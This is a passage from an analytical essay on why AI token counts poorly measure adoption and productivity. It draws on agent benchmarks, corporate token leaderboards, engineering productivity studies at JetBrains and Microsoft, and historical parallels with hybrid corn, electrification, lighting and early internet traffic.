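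Opus read more than 4.5 times as many tokens as Astra for the same 69 problems. Most of the difference came from rereading, since Opus took in only about 2.3 times as much new input. If a company switched from Astra to Opus for this kind of work, its token total would more than quadruple even if it did the same amount of work.

The comparison reflects more than differences between the models. Opus ran in Anthropic's scaffold and the other two in OpenAI's, the count for Opus includes tokens used by its web search tool, and Claude's tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text. Zhang also turned off subagents, so none of the three could hand parts of a problem to copies of itself.

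Using more tokens didn't reliably produce better results. Luna used nearly three times as many tokens as Astra and scored lower. Opus used the most and scored highest, but its lead came from 11 of the 69 problems. Astra did slightly better on the other 58 taken together. On the 30 problems where the reference is the best published solution, Astra came closest to matching it overall.

### Longer runs and failed attempts

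Comparing token use and success rates across different problems is misleading, because hard problems take more tokens and also have lower success rates. Bai and colleagues instead compared runs on the same problem. They ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 real bug reports and ranked the four runs by cost. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. The most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

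Desai and colleagues ranked attempts at the same project by token use. In the lowest fifth, 11.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.3% in the highest fifth. With roughly 260 attempts in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but the results do suggest that the attempts using the most tokens were not much more successful than those using the fewest.

Failed attempts often use more tokens than successful ones. Fan and colleagues tested five scaffolds with three models on 50 bug reports. The gap was largest for the scaffold SWE-agent running GPT-4o mini, which averaged 8.9 million tokens on problems it failed to solve and 1.9 million on those it solved. Since it failed on 90% of the problems, about 98% of its tokens went to failures. The gap was much smaller for Agentless, a scaffold that follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model decide when to stop.

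Failed runs used more tokens partly because the problems were harder. Also, an agent usually stops once it has solved a problem, while one that is stuck may continue until it runs out of budget. In that case the failure causes the long run, so these figures don't show that a tighter limit would have produced more solutions. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that every model failed with 230 that every model solved. On the failures, GPT-5 used under 500,000 more tokens, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more.

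Agents don't always stop once they have a correct solution. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, checked every intermediate solution that agents wrote for 100 programming problems. In Python, Google's small Gemma model typically produced 1,820 tokens before its first correct solution and another 3,628 afterward, while the larger GLM-5.2 produced only 117 afterward. Agents also wrote 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tokens when solving the same problems in OCaml, a relatively rare language, as in Python, with similar success rates for most models.

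Task size explains little of this variation. In Bai and colleagues' data, about 7% of bugs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug expected to take over an hour. The choice of scaffold can matter more. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another.

Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old. Newer models solve more problems and so probably waste a smaller share of their tokens on failures. But people also give them longer tasks, and the quadratic growth applies to successful runs too.

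### The agent share of OpenRouter's tokens

Borri and colleagues use OpenRouter's records to measure how much of its traffic comes from agents. They count a request as agentic if the model calls an external tool. By this definition, agents' share of tokens rose from near zero in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Their share of spending grew more slowly, because the price per agentic token fell.

Cached input likewise rose to between two fifths and a half of all tokens, while reasoning grew more slowly. The cached and agentic shares overlap, so they can't be added together. They fit the results of The Endless Exam fairly well. If half of all tokens come from agents and 90% of those are cached, agents' cached input alone is 45% of all tokens.

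The definition misclassifies some requests. A chatbot that runs a single web search counts as an agent, while a call in which an agent only plans or writes its final answer doesn't. OpenRouter used its own classification for its November 2026 figure of 79%, so part of the increase since April may come from the different definition.

Agents also account for only part of the platform's growth. He et al. put OpenRouter's volume at 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026, a 68-fold increase. If agents sent almost none of the tokens at the start and half at the end, the rest of the traffic still grew about 34-fold. Some of that traffic probably also came from agents, through calls that used no tool, so non-agent traffic likely grew less than 34-fold.

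### Delegated work as a form of diffusion

Defenders of token counts can reply that the tokens agents consume reflect real use of AI. A programmer who delegates a bug fix relies on AI more than someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym, and a company whose agents take over weeks of work has adopted AI more deeply than one whose staff only chat with it. On this view, the problem is that publishers add agents' tokens to chat tokens, and reporting the two separately would solve it.

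I think the reply is right about what counts as use. A measure that left out agents would miss one of the most important ways AI is spreading. But a separate total for agents still wouldn't measure how much work people delegate. Two firms could each give agents 100 tasks and use 295 million and 1.09 billion tokens, because the first firm's agents make 50 calls per task and the second's make 100. The second firm might have harder tasks, or just a less efficient scaffold.

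A further split of the agent total, into new input, cached input and output, would help to tell these cases apart. In the following example, total input rises about tenfold in two ways, with the same starting context and tokens per step as before:

| | Starting point | More people | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tasks | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls per task | 50 | 50 | 167 |
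| New input (billions) | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Cached input (billions) | 2.8 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Total input (billions) | 2.95 | 29.5 | 29.4 |

The totals are almost the same, but new input rises tenfold when more people use agents and only about threefold when tasks get longer. If a publisher reported new and cached input separately, readers could estimate how much of the growth came from rereading.

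The split can't show whether more people are delegating work or the same people are delegating more of it. For that, the publisher would also have to report how many accounts ran agents and how many tasks they started. A count of completed tasks would show how many tokens went to failures. The split also counts some repeated input as new, because cached input expires. If an agent waits too long for a test to finish, the provider has to process the same history again.

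## Engineers' token spending and the work they produce

In early 2026, several large technology companies ranked their engineers by token use or told them how much to spend on tokens. Managers took a high count as a sign that someone had adopted AI, and sometimes that their work was good. Software companies can check these assumptions because they have records of the tokens each engineer uses and the code they write.

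### Leaderboards and spending targets

At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by token use and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company's 85,000 staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The total was roughly half of what OpenRouter processed in a month at the time. The top user used 281 billion tokens, 400 times the average. The employee took the dashboard down two days after the press reported on it.

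Munis estimates the top user's bill at more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. Caching probably made the true cost much lower. If 95% of the tokens were cached and cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would be about $200,000. Gergely's estimate of $900 million for the whole company, published in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, is probably too high for the same reason.

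Amazon wanted at least 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald. That target measures how widely developers use AI, and each could count toward it with one short request a week. But an internal leaderboard ranked staff by tokens used, and some ran agents on trivial tasks to raise their rank. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, writes that Amazon had told employees the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway.

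According to Gergely, Salesforce expected each engineer to spend at least $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool, and showed these minimums in a tool on their computers. Engineers could also look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone spends 5% more than the previous month's average, the average rises by about 80% in a year, regardless of how much work there is to do.

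Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, though *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026) says it was the entire AI budget. Uber's chief operating officer said that the link between tokens and new features "is not there yet".

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the leaderboards, an engineer with a high token count had probably given agents a lot of work. Once a high count brings status or job security, engineers have a reason to raise it in easier ways, and it no longer shows who has delegated real work.

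Engineers can inflate their token counts particularly easily because the employer pays for the tokens and the agent does the work. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 100 model calls, a single request uses 10.9 million input tokens, even if nobody needs the result. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about inflating their own count to avoid looking like a reluctant user. They asked agents questions that the documentation already answered, had them build prototypes to throw away, and used them for jobs that were faster by hand. Such accounts are anecdotal, and nobody has published an estimate of how many tokens engineers waste this way.

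Companies have since pulled back. Amazon closed its leaderboard in May. In September, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Meta says it has always judged people by their contributions, but some employees dispute this. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has limited what its engineers can spend.

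### The case for watching token use

Tracking tokens makes the most sense when a company has just begun to use AI. Amazon's leaderboard worried Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, but he told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. In LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026), Angie Jones, who led work on AI tools at the payments company Block, says token counts helped her track adoption early. She dropped them once adoption was clear, because they showed nothing about productivity.

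Meta has reached that later stage. Agents now help with 93% of its code changes, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. Token use can keep growing even though that share has little room to rise.

Shopify's leaderboard seems to have worked better than the others. Its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were building, which would have exposed anyone padding their token count. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, which has stopped runaway agents and uncovered bugs.

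Some executives argue that heavy spending pays for itself. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process the tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. An engineer who used that much would have to produce 50% more work to keep the cost of each piece of work the same. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is 5 to 10 times more productive. If so, each piece of that engineer's work costs 60% to 80% less than before, but this is only one engineer, and Bosworth picked him because he was the best.

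*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an October memo in which a senior Amazon engineer calls token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity but says usage metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter". The memo advises managers to ask the lightest users why they use AI so little and to check whether the heaviest users produce more.

### The JetBrains study

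Agarwal and colleagues measured that correlation at JetBrains, which had not set a spending target. The company's engineers reach AI models through an internal gateway that records the tokens in every agent call. They matched five weeks of these records, from June 29 to August 2, 2026, to the commits of 404 engineers. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves to a project's code.

Comparing engineers with each other can be misleading. Suppose one engineer typically uses 100 million tokens and makes 12 commits a week, and another uses 10 million and makes 6. The first may simply have a job that involves more coding. The study therefore mainly compares different weeks of the same engineer's work. It tests, for example, whether the first engineer makes more than her usual 12 commits in a week when she uses 200 million tokens. Her role and skill are the same that week, so they can't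 explain any extra commits.

The model for this comparison is

expected tokens = exp(engineer's usual level + level for that week + d × log(commits))

The weekly level captures anything that affected everyone, such as a new model that arrived in the fourth week and soon accounted for 45% of tokens. d is the elasticity of tokens with respect to commits, so if d were 1, tokens would double when commits doubled.

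An engineer uses about 20% more tokens in a week with twice as many commits (an estimated elasticity of 0.26). Conversely, an engineer makes about 10% more commits in a week with twice as many tokens (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%). Both differences can be small because most of the variation in each quantity is unrelated to the other.

Agarwal and colleagues checked two other explanations for the weak link. Commits measure work imprecisely, and random error in a measure makes relationships look weaker. Correcting for this with the number of lines changed raised d to 0.48, still far from 1. The link could also look weak if commits came long after the tokens that helped produce them, but the correlation was highest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days.

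Engineers' token use differs greatly, even in weeks with similar numbers of commits. When the researchers sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits, the 90th percentile of token use within each group was 39 to 240 times the 10th percentile. Commits, lines changed, bug fixes and days with a commit together explained 38% of the variation in token use between engineers and 13% of the variation from week to week.

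This spread also makes it hard to count adopters, because the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of tokens and the count depends on how much use qualifies as adoption. When the programmer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its engineers used agents every week. Yegge answered with a threshold of four million tokens a day, which is less than two of the 50-call tasks in the earlier example would use. Yegge and Google could both be right, since they measured adoption differently.

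### Tokens that do not vary with commits

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many tokens engineers use regardless of how much they commit. Weeks with no commits contain only 4% of all tokens, but some tokens in other weeks may also not have led to commits. To include these, they fitted a curve relating tokens to commits and extended it to zero commits.

The estimated share of tokens that do not vary with the week's output ranges from 39% to 89%, depending on the shape of the curve. The curve that gave 89% predicted far more tokens for weeks without commits than engineers used. The two curves that fit best gave 39% and 42%, so the study concludes that the share is at most about two fifths. This is an upper limit because it includes the tokens that any use of an agent requires and tokens from weeks in which engineers wrote their commits by hand.

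An anonymous survey of 412 JetBrains employees suggests what engineers use some of these tokens for. In 89% of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something besides coding. The most common uses were analyzing data (52%), brainstorming (49%) and research (44%). One respondent had fixed a bug in a system "despite having no prior knowledge of that codebase". In 58% of evaluations, respondents said that in the past month the agent had let them do work they would otherwise have skipped.

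Some respondents also reported losing time, and about half of those who described the cause named wrong or low-quality output. Among all respondents, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

The typical respondent to the JetBrains survey reported saving 10 hours a week. People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a randomized trial of early 2025 tools, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who saved the most time used the most tokens.

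### A weak link to commits is not proof of low value

If an engineer spends two days with an agent studying whether to replace a database and decides against it, there may be no commit, even though the decision could save the company months of work. Commits also leave out design, code review and what engineers learn. In the survey, 59% said that the week's tasks had produced experiments and learning without tangible value so far. Some of that work will prove useful later and some never will, but token counts don't distinguish between the two.

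Engineers also choose when to use agents, which can hide a large benefit. Suppose an engineer makes 8 commits in an easy week with few tokens. In a hard week she would make only 4 with as few tokens, but she uses ten times as many and makes 8 again. The extra agent use doubled her output in the hard week, yet her commits show no relationship to tokens. The data can also overstate the benefit if a burst of motivation leads her to use more tokens and write more code.

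JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so some of the recorded use may be engineers testing the company's own products. Its engineers mostly work on long-established code, where agents may help less. The study compares weeks of lighter and heavier use among people who already use agents, so it can't measure what they gained by starting to use them.

This means we can't use commits to judge how valuable the tokens were, but token counts are still a poor measure of productivity. Some companies divide tokens by commits to judge efficiency, which adds further problems. In a week with twice the usual commits, an engineer uses 1.2 times the usual tokens, so tokens per commit fall by 40% even if she uses the agent as before. The ratio also changes with the model. In weeks when engineers used only the new model, they used 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

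### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared version. Engineers could use as many tokens as they liked.

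The company reached its goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025, when the spending data begin, and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer a month. Pull requests rose only 1.7-fold over that shorter period, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold, from roughly $1.60 to $19.

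The twentyfold increase in token spending started from almost nothing. Between July and April, monthly output rose by about 18 pull requests per developer, and monthly token spending rose by $814 per developer. If AI was responsible for all the extra pull requests, each cost about $45 in tokens, and if it was responsible for half, about $90. By comparison, a developer who costs $15,000 a month and makes 26 pull requests in that time costs the company nearly $580 per pull request. So the extra spending may have been a bargain, although this comparison leaves out the time that colleagues spent on reviews.

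To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. By April 2026 the combined gain was about 1.5-fold. The rest of the company's increase occurred across all developers at once, so this comparison cannot show whether AI caused it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

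Goodhart's law is a concern here too, since the company had made pull requests a target. But engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Code review, which the target didn't measure, suffered. Reviewers had to handle twice as many pull requests each, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality.

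### Light and heavy use at Microsoft

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. It also compared each engineer's weeks with one another, but it counted interactions with Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot instead of tokens, and it included weeks without any Copilot use. For the same amount of time spent coding and browsing the web, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use than in weeks without Copilot, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of heavy use.

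Going from moderate to heavy use thus added almost nothing, which could help explain the JetBrains result. If most of the benefit comes from using AI at all, comparing existing users' lighter and heavier weeks won't show it.

Heilman and colleagues work for the company that sells Copilot, but they tested their result in several ways. Use of Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs did not predict pull requests, so the result does not just reflect weeks when people were keen on AI. The result was also strongest for pull requests that changed many files. They could not rule out that engineers used Copilot more in weeks when their tasks were easier.

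At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing. The tools were different, as agents can take over whole tasks while Copilot in 2025 mostly helped people as they wrote code. Productive developers may also use AI more because they have more to do. It is therefore still uncertain whether heavy use brings diminishing returns.

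### Output for ten times the spending

Companies that sell software for tracking engineers' work have published results too. Their data cover many firms, but the companies disclose only part of their methods and sell products that measure this kind of return. Jellyfish found that the top tenth of developers by AI use merged nearly three times as many pull requests as the bottom tenth, at about 300 times the cost per pull request. Another set of vendor data, summarized in the press, suggests that developers who spend ten times as much merge about twice as many pull requests.

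The table puts the results on a common scale, assuming that each tenfold rise in tokens or spending has the same proportional effect. Agarwal and colleagues made most of these conversions. They calculated a figure of up to 76% for the company in He and colleagues' study, but comparing spending and pull requests from the same months gives about 50%.

| Data | What it compares | Extra output with ten times the tokens or spending |
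|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | The same engineer in different weeks | 35% (7% to 109%) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Different engineers | 30% |
| He and colleagues | One company, July 2025 to April 2026 | 50% |
| Jellyfish (vendor) | Developers with different levels of use | 40% |
| Press summary (vendor) | Developers with different levels of spending | 100% |

In every case, output rises much less than spending. Weave, another vendor, found that merged output per dollar of tokens fell by about 70% during 2026. Output per dollar falls whenever output grows more slowly than spending, even if every additional dollar pays for useful work.

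### From one firm to a national total

Tom's Hardware asks how reliable figures on AI demand are if some of the use is for show. Padding by engineers probably has little effect on the largest totals. If Meta's staff had wasted half of their 60 trillion tokens, those 30 trillion would have been about 0.4% of the combined monthly totals for Google and China that spring. Even several companies of that size could not have changed the sum much. Padding could distort a smaller count more, since 30 trillion tokens equaled about a quarter of OpenRouter's monthly volume.

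The weak link between tokens and output is a bigger problem for anyone who reads national totals as a measure of AI's benefits. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who each make 10 pull requests a week, and 100 of them use agents. The country's token total can rise tenfold in two ways:

- The 100 users each use ten times as many tokens. At the JetBrains rate of 35%, they make 350 more pull requests a week.
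- The other 900 engineers start using agents as much as the first 100 do. With the 12% gain that He and colleagues found at adoption, they make 1,080 more. With Heilman and colleagues' 21% for light use, they make 1,890 more.

In this example, wider use adds three to five times as much output as heavier use for the same number of tokens. The exact ratio means little, because the example counts commits and pull requests as equivalent and assumes the associations are causal. But it shows why forecasts of economic benefits need to account for how many people use AI as well as how many tokens they use.

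Applying these percentages to an actual economy would be a mistake. They come from software engineers, mostly at technology companies, and nobody has shown that using ten times as many tokens would have the same effect at a hospital or a law firm. Much of the national token total also comes from video, search summaries and other uses that have no unit of output comparable to a commit.

Gains at individual firms don't simply add up to the gain for the whole economy either. If a company ships features faster and wins customers from a competitor, its own output rises by more than the country's. The country can gain more than the company does when the company releases a free tool that thousands of others use. AI use can also create extra work for people outside the firm, just as JetBrains employees spent time on their colleagues' AI-generated material. To measure the effect on a whole economy,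 researchers would need data on output and prices across many firms, including those that use no AI.

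## How the spread of hybrid corn, electricity and internet traffic was measured

Economists have also had to separate spread, use and benefit for earlier technologies, and enough time has passed to see which measures worked. Hybrid corn had one of the best measures, largely because American officials already recorded how much corn farmers planted.

### Iowa's corn acreage

Breeders produce hybrid corn seed by crossing inbred lines. The best hybrids clearly outperformed ordinary corn, and American farmers took them up quickly from the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied their spread with a single statistic, the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. In Iowa, that share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

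Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each state's figures:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a+bt))

P(t) is the share in year t, and e is a constant of about 2.718. K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b is the speed of the rise, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The share grows fastest halfway to the ceiling, because each year's growth depends on both the current share and the gap left to the ceiling. The curve never reaches zero, so Griliches dated the start of adoption to when a state reached 10% of its ceiling.

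The equation can be rearranged into a straight line, log(P/(K−P)) = a + bt, and an ordinary regression then gives a and b. For K, Griliches tried different values until the points on the graph fell roughly along a line. Iowa's ceiling was 100% and its speed was 1.02. If t counts years from 1940, its starting date implies that a is about 2.23:

| Year | a + bt | Hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage on the fitted curve |
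|---|---|---|
| 1935 | −2.87 | 5% |
| 1936 | −1.85 | 14% |
| 1937 | −0.83 | 30% |
| 1938 | 0.19 | 55% |
| 1939 | 1.21 | 77% |
| 1940 | 2.23 | 90% |
| 1941 | 3.25 | 96% |

Georgia started about 12 years later than Iowa, with a speed of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%. Going from a tenth to nine tenths of the ceiling took about 4.3 years in Iowa and 8.8 in Georgia.

The method works because the denominator, total corn acreage, is known. Suppose an analyst in 1937 had only the sales of hybrid seed in Iowa. If farmers used the same amount of seed per acre throughout, sales had risen nearly sixfold in two years. Another sixfold rise by 1939 would have covered about 170% of the state's corn land, so growth had to slow. The analyst would have needed the acreage figures to see this, and to see that hybrids already covered almost a third of the land.

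A token count resembles the seed sales. Nobody knows the largest number of tokens that a country could usefully process, so China's 500 trillion tokens a day cannot be expressed as a percentage of that maximum. But the number of firms or people using AI can be expressed as a share of all firms or people.

Griliches's measure reflected both how many farmers used hybrid seed and how much of their land they planted with it. A farmer who tried hybrid seed on one field in ten counted as a tenth of an adopter, and large farms counted for more than small ones. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of all work done with AI's help. That share could not exceed 100%, but no agency records work as thoroughly as crop reporters recorded corn.

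The study also separated farmers' willingness to adopt from their opportunity. Breeders had to develop different hybrids for each region, and the South had no satisfactory ones before the mid-1940s, so calling southern farmers slow made no sense. Griliches linked the date adoption began in each state to seed producers' decisions, and the speed and final level of adoption mainly to how much farmers stood to gain. Low AI use in a country may likewise reflect models that handle its languages badly, rather than reluctance among its people.

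The ceiling is the hardest part to forecast, because early data give little indication of where a curve will level off. It was 65% in North Dakota and 53% in Louisiana. Griliches called the curve a "summary device" and did not claim that adoption had to follow it. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) returned to the question with more recent data and other measures of speed.

### From shafts to motors

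For factories, the counterpart of corn acreage was the horsepower available to drive machinery. In American manufacturing, electric motors supplied less than 5% of this horsepower in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929 (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). These figures show how quickly electricity replaced steam, but not how factories used their motors.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first electric factories kept this system but replaced the engine with a motor. At one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Others fitted a motor to every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, which became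 the most common method only after the First World War.

Unit drive saved energy, but driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of production costs. Manufacturers benefited more from being able to rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and add departments without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early adopters, who may have had better results than most.

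Kilowatt-hour counts would have missed this reorganization, which was the change that mattered most, and could even have fallen as factories made it. Devine cites estimates that the shafts and belts in steam-driven factories used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Suppose a factory with one large motor uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day and loses half of them to friction in the shafts. After switching to unit drive, it needs 500 for the same work. If the new layout also raises output by a quarter, it needs 625, which is still 37.5% less than before.

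Motor capacity, by contrast, can overstate how far electricity has spread. With unit drive, each machine has its own motor, which must be strong enough for that machine's heaviest load, so total capacity was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group. If one factory has 100 horsepower of steam and another has 100 horsepower of electric group drive, half of the horsepower is electric. If the electric factory switches to unit drive and installs 500 horsepower, the electric share rises to 83%, although still only one of the two factories is electric. This probably explains some of the rise from 53% to 78% in the 1920s. Power capacity per unit of capital in manufacturing rose 36% in that decade, and Devine considers unit drive the main reason.

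Sales by electric utilities would also have been misleading because factories increasingly bought electricity instead of generating it themselves. The share of factories' electric motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Devine's figures imply that total electric motor capacity grew about 3.4-fold over the decade, while the part running on purchased electricity grew about 5.3-fold. Utility sales would therefore have overstated the spread of electric motors, much as a rising market share makes OpenRouter's growth exceed the market's.

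The most useful statistic would have been the share of machines with their own motors, but nobody collected comprehensive data on it. Devine had to infer the timing from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. Statistical agencies could avoid the same gap for AI by asking firms now how they have reorganized their work, because those changes will be hard to reconstruct later.

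### The delay before productivity rose

Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose only 12% between 1909 and 1919, while the electric share of horsepower more than doubled. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise.

Devine's account suggests several reasons for the delay. Few manufacturers wanted to scrap engines and shafts that still worked, so new methods spread mainly through new plants. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors. Many small firms had no access to electricity until the utilities expanded. A shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn line shafts in 1962.

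The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing it with the delay for computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), David urged economists to judge how the information revolution affected productivity over a suitably long period. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he weighed three explanations for Solow's puzzle: that the statistics missed the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, and that the gains were real but slow to arrive.

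David favored the third explanation. A technology that changes the whole economy needs new equipment, skills, laws and ways of organizing work, which usually take decades to put in place. He added that success was not guaranteed, because firms can spend years on arrangements that turn out not to work. The many new products also make older statistics less reliable during the change. The history of electrification fits this explanation but can't prove it, because much else changed in American industry after the war.

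For AI, the comparison means that token use can be high while productivity figures stay weak for a long time, and both measurements can be correct. A company that adds a model to its existing procedures resembles a mill that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, for example, engineers wrote code in a new way, but colleagues still had to review it, and review suffered. A company that redesigned the whole process might gain more while using fewer tokens.

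If token use rises but productivity doesn't, however, organizations may be slow to reorganize around AI, or AI may do less than its users hope. So the delay alone is not evidence that gains will come later. With electricity, economists could tell which explanation was right only after the gains had appeared in the 1920s.

The kilowatt-hour is a fixed unit, so a fall in electricity use per unit of output meant that factories were using energy more efficiently. The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, so a company's token use per unit of output could fall just because its supplier changed the tokenizer.

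### Light and the energy that produces it

People buy electricity for what it does, such as turning a machine or lighting a room. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) showed how much it matters whether economists measure the energy or the service. The service here is light, measured in lumen-hours. A lumen-hour is the light a one-lumen source gives in an hour, and a candle gives about 13 lumens.

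Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists Nordhaus's figures for the efficiency of different lamps. Converted to the light obtained from one kilowatt-hour of energy, they are:

| Source of light | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Whale-oil candle (spermaceti) | 101 |
| Early gas lamp | 246 |
| Electric bulb, 1883 | 2,600 |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 14,167 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68,278 |

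A household that used the same amount of electricity for lighting in 1992 as in 1883 could have had 26 times as much light. Replacing a traditional 60-watt bulb with an equally bright fluorescent one cut electricity use by 79%. Metered electricity use therefore does not show how the amount of light changed.

Prices can mislead in the same way. According to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), Nordhaus found that the prices of the things people bought to make light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, while the price per lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. He concluded that traditional price indexes overstate the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, and therefore understate the growth in the amount of light people bought.

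*Seven centuries of energy services* applies the same idea to the quantity of lighting used in the United Kingdom. By 2000, lighting cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much.

Tokens correspond to the energy a lamp uses, and the finished work corresponds to the light it produces. Quality-adjusted token prices are an attempt to do for AI what Nordhaus did for lamps.

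But AI has no equivalent of the lumen. A translation, a bug fix and an hour of roleplay have no common physical unit, and benchmark scores are a rough substitute. Even light is hard to measure over time, because old light sources had other uses. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* points out that a wood fire also kept people warm and cooked their food, so counting all the work of gathering wood towards lighting overstates the labour that early light required. Many AI products have the same problem, since one subscription may cover writing, coding and search.

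### "Doubling every 100 days"

In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce published a report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, equivalent to 12.5-fold growth a year. Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was only about doubling each year. Their figures cover the US backbone, the long-distance links that connect local networks.

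| December | Traffic per month (terabytes) | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2-fold |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2-fold |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2-fold |
| 1995 | unknown | unknown |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold in two years |
| 1997 | 3,000 | 2-fold |

The claim had been roughly true for a short time. Traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days. Millions of people went online in those years, and web browsers displayed pages full of pictures, which take far more data than text. Growth had slowed by the time the department published its report.

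The figure for 1995 is missing because the government had stopped funding the backbone, and with it the public traffic records. The private carriers that took over did not release detailed data. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore estimated traffic at the end of 1997 from several directions:

| Starting point | Calculation | Backbone traffic per month (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Home users | 20 million accounts, online 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits a second, make about 1,000; offices should at least double this | at least 2,000 |
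| Public exchange points between networks | 1,200, assumed to be 30% of all traffic | 4,000 |
| The carrier MCI | 740, assumed to be 20% to 30% of all traffic | 2,500–3,700 |

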